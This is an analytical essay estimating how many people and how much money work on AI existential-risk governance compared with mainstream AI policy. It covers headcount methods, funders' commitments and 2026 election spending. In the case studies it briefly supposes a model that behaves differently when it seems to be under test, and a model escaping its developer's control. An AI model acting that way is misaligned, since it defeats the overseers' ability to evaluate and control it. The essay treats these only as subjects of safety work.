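A company will probably use much the same tests and security measures against an AI disaster that kills fifty people as against one that causes extinction, though the two differ enormously in scale. Hilton found this kind of overlap in biosecurity, between ordinary bad pandemics and those that could end civilisation, but thought it was mostly absent from AI. A compliance lawyer at an AI company who spent 2023 on privacy notices may have spent part of 2026 on the company's plan for catastrophic risk. She would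 then have more weight in a count of the field, even though her employer and job title are the same. If she never writes the words "existential risk", a count of documents that mention it would miss her too.

The average weight in mainstream policy may still not have risen very far, because the new duties apply to a handful of companies and occupy a small share of the people who work on AI policy. Most of those people still work on hospitals, schools, jobs and copyright. The overlap could also shrink if a government repealed a law or told its officials to put all their effort into child safety, or if companies learned to satisfy the rules with documents that change nothing. Any weight therefore needs a date and a jurisdiction, since a figure based on the British civil service of 2020 is of little use for Brussels or Sacramento in 2026.

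### Krueger's objections

David Krueger, a machine-learning academic who works on AI safety, raised four objections in the comments under the 80,000 Hours estimate. He thought stressing how few people work "directly" on existential risk was somewhat likely to be counterproductive, especially if done carelessly.

Two of the objections concern the effect of publishing such a number. Krueger wrote that it encourages an us-versus-them mentality and risks making AI researchers who have begun to worry on their own feel that they don't count. He may well be right, and that is a reason to present a headcount tactfully, but neither objection shows that the headcount is wrong.

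Krueger's other two objections concern the count itself. He argued that many researchers who are left out do work that is technically indistinguishable from the work of those who are included. For example, a method that makes a model's reasoning easier to inspect is equally useful whether its inventor wanted to prevent extinction or reduce customer complaints. He also argued that the people included don't know which work reduces existential risk most. There is little consensus on this, and he suspected that some of it was the product of an insular community.

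I don't think a better definition of "directly" can answer the argument from indistinguishable work. If two people produce the same thing, a measure of existing resources should count both or neither. Hilton's best defence is that he wanted a number that would be truthful across a range of plausible definitions, and that he thought moving from 300 to 400 people made little difference to anyone's decision. That is fair for a change of a third, but the definition does matter when it determines whether to include a large outside group, which could make the total several times larger.

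Krueger's point about uncertainty is also a problem for weighted counts, since someone who doesn't know what lowers the risk can't say whether 0.05 or 0.3 is the better weight. He proposed clarifying which kinds of work help most with existential safety, seeking agreement on this beyond the existing community, and encouraging more people to focus on it explicitly. In effect, he wanted a larger group of people to work out the weights in public.

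### Three rules and five hard cases

Counting the field requires a rule for whom to include. A motive rule includes people who do their work to lower existential risk. A topic rule includes people who work on dangers such as loss of control, whatever their reasons. An effect rule weights people by how much their work changes the risk. The formula requires effect, but nobody can observe that directly. Topic is the easiest to count, and motive helps predict what people will do in situations their instructions don't cover.

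| Case | Motive rule | Topic rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement official at the EU AI Office | In if she took the job because of existential risk | In for her work on loss of control, out for her work on copyright | Positive if companies change what they build or release |
| Auditor under a state frontier-AI law | Usually out | In | Positive if audits uncover real lapses, about zero if they are a formality |
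| Cybersecurity evaluator | Varies | Disputed | Positive if results delay a dangerous release or improve security |
| Bias researcher whose audit methods others reuse | Out | Out | Positive once others reuse them |
| Lobbyist whose work speeds up AI | Sometimes in | Usually out | Negative if faster progress raises the risk |

The enforcement official's time is the easiest to divide, because the European code covers copyright in one chapter and safety and security in another. If she spends two days a week on the safety and security chapter, a rule based on topic can count her as 0.4 of a full-time worker. Her motive still matters if she helps decide which company to investigate first.

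An auditor with no interest in existential risk may spend all day checking whether a developer follows its published plan for preventing such risks. (California's law doesn't require an outside audit, but it does require large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.) Most of her value depends on what happens when she finds a problem. If a clean report reassures officials about a dangerous model, her weight could even be negative.

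The cybersecurity evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer systems. She may want to protect banks, or she may worry that a model with those skills could escape its developer's control, and her test could be the same either way. The European code would put her work among systemic risks, while Nguyen and Barnett would call it indirect. Sorting work by topic is also less objective than it looks, because people define the topics differently. In the discussion under *Is AI safety still neglected*, two commenters found they were using "technical AGI safety" for different sets of topics. One meant only topics directly connected with AGI, while the other included technical work on preventing conflict, much of which would also apply to conflicts between people.

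Only the effect rule includes the bias researcher. Suppose she detects discrimination by sending a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Years later, another team adapts her design to check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be under test. Her contribution to lowering existential risk is the work she saved that team, perhaps a few months of a specialist's time. A count made in the year she published would have missed this contribution, and a later count would include it only if someone traced the method back to her. Cases like hers suggest that strict counts are too low, though nobody knows how common such cases are.

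Suppose a lobbyist gets planning permission for data centres in half the usual time. If she sincerely believes that her country can prevent a catastrophe only by building advanced AI before a rival does, a rule that defines the field by people's motives would include her. Someone who thinks that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe would give her work a negative weight.

Negative weights can make the field look more neglected because people are making matters worse. If the 10,000 mainstream workers in the earlier example had an average weight of −0.1, effective resources would fall from 1,100 to 100. One more dedicated worker would then increase them by 1% instead of 0.091%, so the field would look eleven times as neglected. That would be right if the lobbyists simply undid earlier work, so that newcomers could do the same easy tasks again. More often, opponents make the next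 bill harder to pass, and an extra worker achieves less than she would have without them. It is better to leave opponents out of the total and lower the estimate of solvability.

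## Counting the people

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI governance. Every published headcount of existential-risk work starts with someone listing organisations, guessing how many people at each do the relevant work, and adding up the guesses. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work or the same amount split among several people.

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese, who has made the most detailed public counts, put most trust in web pages that listed an organisation's researchers, then in the word of people who worked there, then in the names on papers and forum posts, and least in LinkedIn. Each entry still took some judgement. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that studies the ethics of AI as well as its risks, he first guessed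 ten people, with a range of five to 70. The centre's website listed 21 research fellows, but many of them also worked elsewhere. A reader found only five names on the page about the relevant subject. McAleese had already counted one of the five at another centre, another didn't seem to work on safety, and he settled on a final estimate of four.

### Estimates up to 2023

Most early estimates covered only technical research. McAleese collected several of them, including about 50 people in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that about ten groups had about ten researchers each, up from a total of about 30 researchers in 2017.

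80,000 Hours' own figure, which included governance, was 300 until December 2022, when Hilton raised it to 400. He had spent three or four hours on the first number and about two days on the second. He said the increase reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the field. He made three estimates and took their geometric mean, which gives one very high figure less influence than an ordinary average would.

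| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, the community database | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 list, adapted | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 |

The technical figures differ by a factor of three, mainly because Leech's method includes a share of academic computer science. The governance figures are closer, but the lists behind them were incomplete. One of McAleese's readers complained that AI Watch left out several well-known researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the largest employers in the field.

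Hilton gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total. He also estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so that estimate is close to a guess.

McAleese's 2022 count put about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and research about the field itself. A reader argued that the non-technical figure should be closer to 55, because several of the listed groups had few or no full-time AI safety researchers. McAleese removed two organisations, lowered his numbers for others, added some he had missed, and kept his rounded figure of 100.

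### The 2025 count

In September 2025, McAleese raised his estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE, or 1,100 in all (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*). 80,000 Hours now cites this total. It is the best published starting point because readers can check the list of organisations behind it.

The 2025 list covers more kinds of work than the 2022 list was meant to. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and gave bias as an example of what he left out. The 2025 list has 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, both known mainly for work on AI's present effects on people. It also has 50 at the European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry and a tenth of the non-technical total. Part of that office's work, such as getting European firms to use AI, has little to do with loss of control.

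The technical list, by contrast, has only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One reader was surprised that the numbers were so small, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and output, and had counted only teams that work on safety full-time. He accepted that this could miss many staff who spend only part of their time on safety. The non-technical list has ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and no entry for Anthropic's policy staff.

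Readers found other omissions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the ten listed, and argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The list leaves out academics who do the same work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. It also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group founded by a former congressman. That group has 34 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), which would make it the third-largest non-technical entry.

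Another reader suggested, based on McAleese's own revisions, that the true number of technical researchers was 50 to 100% higher than his latest count. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 had been at work in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count adds people who had been working unnoticed for years, the latest one probably misses many as well. But part of the revision comes from a change in McAleese's model, which now assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it opened. That assumption raises the figure for 2016 even if he discovered nobody new.

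Some entries are too high. McAleese had cut Leverhulme to four people in 2022 but later listed it at 25. A researcher there told him that perhaps a quarter of those were relevant, which would make it about six, and McAleese agreed that he could lower the entry.

### How fast non-technical work is growing

If 100 people became 500 in three years, non-technical work grew by about 71% a year, but McAleese gives a rate of about 30%. For technical work, the two methods give similar rates, 26% and 21%. Readers can see from his list why the non-technical rates differ.

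| Comparison | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 post against the 2025 post | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| The 2025 list, from 2010 to 2025 | 10 | 489 | 30% |
| The 2025 list, from 2022 to 2025 | 294 | 489 | 18% |

The last two rows use the organisations in his printed table, which have 489 people in total, and follow his rule of assigning each one its present staff from its founding. On that basis the field already had 294 people in 2022, nearly three times as many as he counted at the time. The fivefold rise between the two posts is therefore a factor of about 2.9 from revising the 2022 count, multiplied by about 1.7 from organisations that opened afterwards.

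Some of that 2.9 is real growth that the back-dating hides. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had about four people in the 2022 count and has 20 in the 2025 list, but the back-dated series counts all 20 from 2022. Some of it only reflects a change in whom to include, as with Leverhulme's jump from four to 25. Nobody can separate the two without going through every organisation's old staff pages, so the true growth rate for those three years could lie almost anywhere between 18% and 71%.

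The 30% growth rate is also less reliable than it looks. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical numbers well, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate falls over time. His figure matches the average annual growth from 2010 to 2025. The only organisation on the list in 2010 is DeepMind, which is counted as having the ten governance staff it has today. DeepMind opened that year and can hardly have employed ten people on governance. If it had two, the average would be 44%.

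One reader thought the graphs showed governance growing more slowly than technical safety, but the headline totals show it growing nearly three times as fast. The same reader estimated that the research side of AI development was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, technical safety was growing more slowly than the work it is meant to make safe, though the same back-dating problem affects that comparison.

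McAleese offers one measure that doesn't depend on his list, the number of researchers with "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles. It rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025, or about 88% a year. But anyone who studies hospital algorithms or copyright can use the label, so the count describes AI policy as a whole. Some of the rise must also come from established scholars adding a fashionable term.

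### An American count of researchers and advocates

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, separately counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and used the ratio to argue that the field should move people into advocacy.

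He worked from websites and LinkedIn pages and sorted people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government-relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers, and people who work on recruitment, fundraising or conferences. He also left out his own staff of ten, who he expected would soon need other jobs for lack of funding.

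His count of 258 people extends beyond those focused on existential risk. He included people with a broad range of opinions, as long as they seemed to support some form of active AI governance, and excluded only those who wanted to speed AI up or leave decisions entirely to companies. Some of the 258 would therefore count as mainstream under a stricter rule.

Readers can't tell how many, because Green-Lowe didn't publish the list, though he offered to show it privately to people with a good reason. He said that some organisations that seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risk take care to present themselves as ordinary think tanks covering many issues, and that others fear attacks from politicians. He thought this caution was misguided but respected it.

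The two counts can be compared roughly. McAleese's non-technical list has about 160 to 190 people at non-government organisations headquartered in the United States. Green-Lowe found 258, even though he excluded Epoch AI, which accounts for 20 of McAleese's. Replacing McAleese's American entries with Green-Lowe's figure would bring the world total to about 600. The two also disagree about particular organisations outside the United States. Green-Lowe counts 12 research staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, while McAleese counts five.

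### Where "a few thousand" comes from

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI. It starts from McAleese's count of 1,100, which it says may be too low because that count covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It gives no calculation for the higher estimate and no list of the additional people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate and adds that not all of these people work on the danger that AI systems will seize power. The rest work on other major risks, which may include the misuse of AI to make weapons or to concentrate power in a few hands.

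When a newsletter reader asked Todd for a breakdown by risk, he replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates but hadn't published them. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misaligned AI. Todd has followed the field for more than a decade, so his view deserves some weight, but it is hard to reconcile with McAleese's list, which reaches only 1,100 even after including dozens of people who work on other things. Either McAleese missed many safety researchers in universities and companies, or Todd defines the work more broadly.

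People in training could also account for part of the gap. An April 2026 survey of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, and gave a guess of several hundred for governance fellowships. Hilton's rules would exclude these fellows, but a count of everyone who spent part of 2026 on AI safety could easily exceed 3,000. But many fellowships last only a few months, so the total in full-time years would be much smaller.

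A newer count exists but seems to be unpublished. In the spring of 2026, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to estimate the staff and spending of every organisation in the field. The contractor expected MATS to release the results later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes some of the difficulties. The same name turned up in a senior position at four organisations, because funders often become advisers to the groups they fund. Staff pages don't list contractors, so the count missed them, including the contractor who made it. Many websites had a statement of concern and a contact address but no sign of any work. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, spent perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI risk and the rest on subjects such as climate and global health. The contractor expected such mixed cases to become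 far more common.

### The mainstream side

Nobody has published a McAleese-style list for mainstream AI policy. The available figures cover separate parts of it, and each counts something different.

Staff numbers at public bodies offer the closest comparison. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people. Because this figure counts staff at a named organisation, it can be compared with McAleese's list, as long as nobody is counted twice. If 50 of the AI Office's staff work on existential risk, as he counts them, about 75 work on mainstream policy. Kirsten's old figure for the British government is also roughly comparable, because it counts posts, and a post is usually one person's full-time work.

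Registered lobbyists are far more numerous. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, found that about 3,400 people lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2023, more than double the number in 2022. But that total would include a hospital chain's lobbyist who raised AI as one of 20 subjects that year. If the average lobbyist spent between a twentieth and a quarter of her time on AI, the total would be equivalent to between 170 and 850 FTE. It also includes lobbyists for groups that worry about extinction, and it leaves out policy staff who write papers and never register.

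The largest group probably works inside ordinary companies. Banks, insurers and retailers now employ people to check that the AI they buy or build complies with the law. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance staff, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for its 2025 report on the profession, and 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance. The work is therefore widespread among the kinds of firms that answer such surveys, but the 77% can't be turned into a headcount. The respondents aren't a random sample of companies, and "working on AI governance" could mean a department of 30 or one lawyer working on it part-time.

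CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, has used a better method to count people who build AI. It first defined the job, then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise that job in American vacancy notices from January 2010 to February 2026. It found about 1.6 million matching notices. Because a company may advertise the same post twice or never fill it, CSET used a separate database of employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce. The same procedure could count people whose main job is AI policy or compliance, including those at organisations that no one in the AI safety community has heard of. But it would be hard to separate those who work on existential risk from those in mainstream AI policy, because people rarely state their motives in their profiles.

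### The comparison with climate change

To show how small the field is, 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and is only one of many organisations working on climate change and environmental protection. (One source for the figure gives 3,000 and another gives 4,459.) It also notes that the World Health Organization has more than 8,000 staff.

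Environmental work as a whole surely employs far more people than AI existential-risk work, and no plausible correction to the counts would change that. But the comparison is an unfair measure of neglectedness for two reasons. First, much of the Nature Conservancy's work is buying and looking after land, which protects wildlife whether or not it does much for the climate. Second, the AI figure, unlike the environmental one, covers only people working on the worst outcomes. 80,000 Hours leaves out the AI equivalent of a forest ranger, which is something like a bank's compliance officer. A fairer comparison for Hilton's 400 would be people working specifically on the chance that climate change ends civilisation, and there are probably not many of them.

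McAleese's readers had a similar argument. One compared his 1,100 with the Office for National Statistics' figure of 690,900 FTE in British "green jobs" in 2023, and another objected that those aren't research jobs. McAleese preferred to compare AI safety with large technical projects, such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, or the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000 plus some 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. He got the project figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough, and he chose projects that succeeded or are still running. His comparisons also bear on how many people would be enough rather than on how neglected the field is now.

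None of these comparisons includes the number of people working in the rest of AI policy. Someone who has already decided to work on AI policy needs that number to see which part of it has fewer people.

### Low, middle and high counts

The existential-risk figures in the table below come from the counts already described. The mainstream figures are much weaker because they depend on untested assumptions. The low estimate assumes that 20 governments each have 50 AI policy posts, the number Kirsten thought Britain had. The middle estimate adds 850 FTE for American lobbyists and a guess of about 1,000 for charities, universities and lobbyists elsewhere. The high estimate adds two full-time compliance staff at each of 10,000 companies, and both numbers are guesses.

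| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existential-risk work, including technical research | About 1,000: McAleese's list without the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the European AI Office and three quarters of Leverhulme | 1,400 to 1,700: his full list, with technical staff raised by 50 to 100% for omissions | A few thousand: everyone focused on the most important risks from advanced AI, in 80,000 Hours' judgement |
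| Governance part of existential-risk work | About 390: the same exclusions | About 500: McAleese's full non-technical list | About 600: the same list, with Green-Lowe's figure for the United States |
| Mainstream AI policy | About 1,000: government posts only | About 3,000: plus lobbyists, charities and universities | About 23,000: plus compliance staff in companies |

The fairest comparison for a policy career is between the last two rows, because the other comparison includes technical researchers on only one side. Using the middle figures, mainstream AI policy has about six times as many people as the governance part of existential-risk work. Pairing the low figure for one group with the high figure for the other gives a range from less than twice as many to nearly 60 times as many.

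Compliance staff account for most of that range. They apply rules that other people have made, so someone who wants to write laws or advise ministers can reasonably leave them out, which probably brings the ratio below ten. Someone choosing between a bank's AI governance team and an AI safety institute should include them. For that choice, a decent count of corporate staff would be more useful than another attempt to work out whether existential-risk governance has 400 people or 600.

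## Counting the money

Money is easier to count than people because it doesn't require estimating how much of each person's time goes to AI safety. But published totals often mix pledges with payments, and one year's grants with five years' worth.

### Making totals comparable

In 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million to give ordinary people more say over AI. The foundations will spread this over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, the figure to compare with other funders' annual budgets.

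Funding totals also depend on whether they count pledges or payments. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders, relays three totals for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By late September 2026 the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements, and paid out nearly $200 million. The amount paid out is the best of the three for judging how much work is going on now.

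Money that passes through several funders can be counted more than once. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says about $2.8 million would go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a joint funding round called Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million would seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Adding together donors' gifts to the old fund, its transfer to Lightcone Commons and Lightcone Commons' grants would count some dollars three times. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals causes the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to a safety research group from several funders, whose own totals should already include them.

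Company, government and philanthropic money should be counted separately because they buy different things. In October 2026, Nvidia promised computing time valued at $250 million over five years for British safety and security research. That averages $50 million a year, but computing time can't be used to pay lobbyists or lawyers.

### Existential-risk work

In his 2022 article for 80,000 Hours, Hilton estimated that funders had spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. (He added that even a low estimate of $1 billion for spending on making AI more capable would be around 100 times as much. It would be 20 times.)

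The 2025 figures in Manifund's list add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund's figure combines two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's description doesn't mention policy, so its figure may leave out some governance grants. Neither source gives the share that went to governance, which is the figure most relevant to someone considering a policy career.

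Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Many of these grants last for several years. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together, these two grants add about $138 million to this year's commitments but only about $58 million to a year's spending.

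One can allow for this by spreading each year's commitments evenly over the length of the grants. If every grant lasted two years, half of the 2025 and 2026 commitments, or $675 million, would fall in 2026. If every grant lasted three years, a third of the 2024–2026 commitments, or about $506 million, would fall in 2026. The last column of the table uses this range, along with more cautious figures for four other funders.

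| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Cautious figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | $506m to $675m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | $0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | $60m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $30m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | $60m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | $45m |
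| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | $93m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | $858m to $1,027m |

The OpenAI Foundation gets a zero because it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, though it may well have paid some. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's figure is a maximum that also covers animal welfare and other subjects. Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million by August.

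Some of the remaining figures are a little high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave only 86% of its 2025 grants to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some money is also counted twice, since Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the six smaller funders. But the overlaps that Manifund mentions and the Long-Term Future Fund's transfer probably total less than $20 million.

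Even the cautious total is 17 to 20 times the figure for 2020. Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, may make a fuller history possible. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. The database includes guesses where funders publish nothing, so part of that rise may come from better records of old grants.

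Government funding is harder to classify. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute also works on crime and cyberattacks, so even a generous definition of existential-risk work would cover only part of its budget. Its Alignment Project is easier to classify, but the project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences as well as the government, and nobody has published how much each gave. Counting all of the project's more than £27 million as government money would overstate the public contribution, and adding it to the table above would count some philanthropic money twice.

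The cost of safety teams inside AI companies is probably the largest gap in the spending data. Companies don't usually publish it, and an outsider would struggle to separate research on controlling a model from research on making it a better product.

### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Funding in the coming years could be far larger than all these figures. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

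Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion earlier in the year, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The pledge therefore tripled in value within months without any charity receiving more money. It can also shrink. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below the offer price the following week and that the founders can withdraw their pledges. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

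Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are preparing for it too. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to existential risk, it would receive $560 million a year, about as much as the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Both shares are invented for illustration.

### Mainstream AI policy

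Humanity AI, at $100 million a year, is the largest clearly labelled foundation programme on the mainstream side. It covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and "security" includes driverless cars and automated decisions about loans. Some of this work, such as improving how schools use AI, isn't policy.

Some of the $500 million will go into a pooled fund, and the rest will be "aligned" grants that each of the ten foundations makes from its own budget. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced one batch of these aligned grants. The foundations describe the money as new, but an outsider can't easily tell whether MacArthur would have made some of those grants anyway.

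Public research money is spread across many programmes. For example, the US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced $20 million in 2023 for a university institute on trustworthy AI in law and society. That is $4 million a year over five years, and much of it pays for computer science. A complete total would require judging how much of each grant counts as policy work, for hundreds of grants in dozens of countries.

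Civil-society groups publish accounts, but adding their budgets to the foundations' spending would count money twice whenever a Humanity AI member funds one of the groups. It is safer to count only the groups' spending or only the foundations'. Nobody seems to have done this for AI policy.

Most mainstream money probably never appears as a grant, because governments and companies pay their own staff. The previous section's middle estimate was about 3,000 mainstream workers. If we guess that each costs $150,000 a year in salary and overheads, the total is $450 million. Including compliance staff raises the estimate to about 23,000 people and $3.5 billion. So although existential-risk work appears to receive several times as much philanthropic money as mainstream AI policy, mainstream policy may well have more money overall.

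### Lobbying and elections

Political spending should be a third category because much of it pays for one side to defeat the other, and that opposition affects what an extra worker can achieve.

Federal disclosures give companies' total lobbying spending. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000, and Meta more than $24 million. Meta's total covered every issue it lobbied on, and the forms don't show how much went to AI. These 2024 figures are probably well below today's.

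Election spending is larger and more recent. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of such committees launched in August 2025, wants faster AI development and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Opposing groups, some backed by Anthropic, want stronger safeguards and more freedom for states to regulate.

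Totals for the 2026 congressional elections differ mainly because news outlets counted different things.

| What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money Leading the Future says it raised in the second half of 2025 | $125m |
| Money its main committee reported raising directly | $50.3m |
| Primary spending by the two biggest AI networks | $50.7m |
| Leading the Future's spending on candidates to 20 October | about $34m |
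| Spending by groups for stronger safeguards to 20 October | about $39m |
| Pro-AI groups' spending on candidates, without non-profits that can hide their donors | over $29m |

The fundraising figures come from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). That article also cites the $50.7 million that Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two figures to 20 October come from CNBC's analysis of federal filings, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The UA.News article gives a total of $78.5 million for both sides, but its figures for the two sides add up to $73 million. The last row comes from a Newsweek analysis reported in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026).

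By CNBC's count, supporters of safeguards spent slightly more on candidates than Leading the Future did. Comparing their spending with the $125 million Leading the Future raised can obscure this. But unspent money can still have an effect if a politician decides not to provoke a group with a large bank balance.

In the most expensive contest, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote much of New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost the primary 39% to 35%. But two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans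 with support from AI super PACs lost. Several Republicans backed by the safeguards side also lost. These results are a poor guide to the effect of the spending, because candidates win and lose for many other reasons.

Only some of the $39 million for safeguards should count as existential-risk spending. Voters and donors may support state AI laws because they worry about children using chatbots, and the committees advertise on whichever issues win votes.

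### Short of money, or short of people

The Center for AI Policy, whose director Jason Green-Lowe counted American researchers and advocates, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had spent two years asking Congress for strict rules on the most dangerous AI systems, including licences and independent audits. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides, and three offices accepted their edits to draft bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once, but the other major funders turned it down. Existential-risk funders gave more than half a billion dollars in 2025, and the center's employees were willing to continue.

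People close to the center disagree about the reason. One former employee says it hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early over its direction. The former employee also argues that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly because a clumsy advocate can turn a safety issue into a partisan one. American tax law also discourages funding, since gifts to organisations that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible and many foundations can't make them. The former employee guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of perhaps $800 million a year in AI safety funding, but thought the share could be anywhere between 1% and 15%.

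The closure alone can't show whether advocacy was short of money or funders doubted this group. Open Philanthropy had recommended a substantial gift to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was willing to fund some advocacy. But the case does show that a field can have plenty of money while people in one part of it can't get paid.

A year later, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, described the opposite shortage. It wrote in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time was its main constraint. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that organisations are scarcer than money or trained people, because fellowships produce researchers faster than anyone founds organisations to employ them. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing manager doubts that spending more hours reviewing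 applications would help much. He thinks funders more often lack the judgement to spot good ideas that others have overlooked.

Money is plentiful overall, but evidently too little of it reaches small grants. In 2026 a new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for a $1 million pot. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33, at an average of about $30,000. Funding the other 58 at that average would have cost about $1.8 million, a tiny amount compared with Coefficient's budget, though some of them may have found money elsewhere. Small donors also have fewer funds to give to. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation can't apply its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to that fund's successor, and that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

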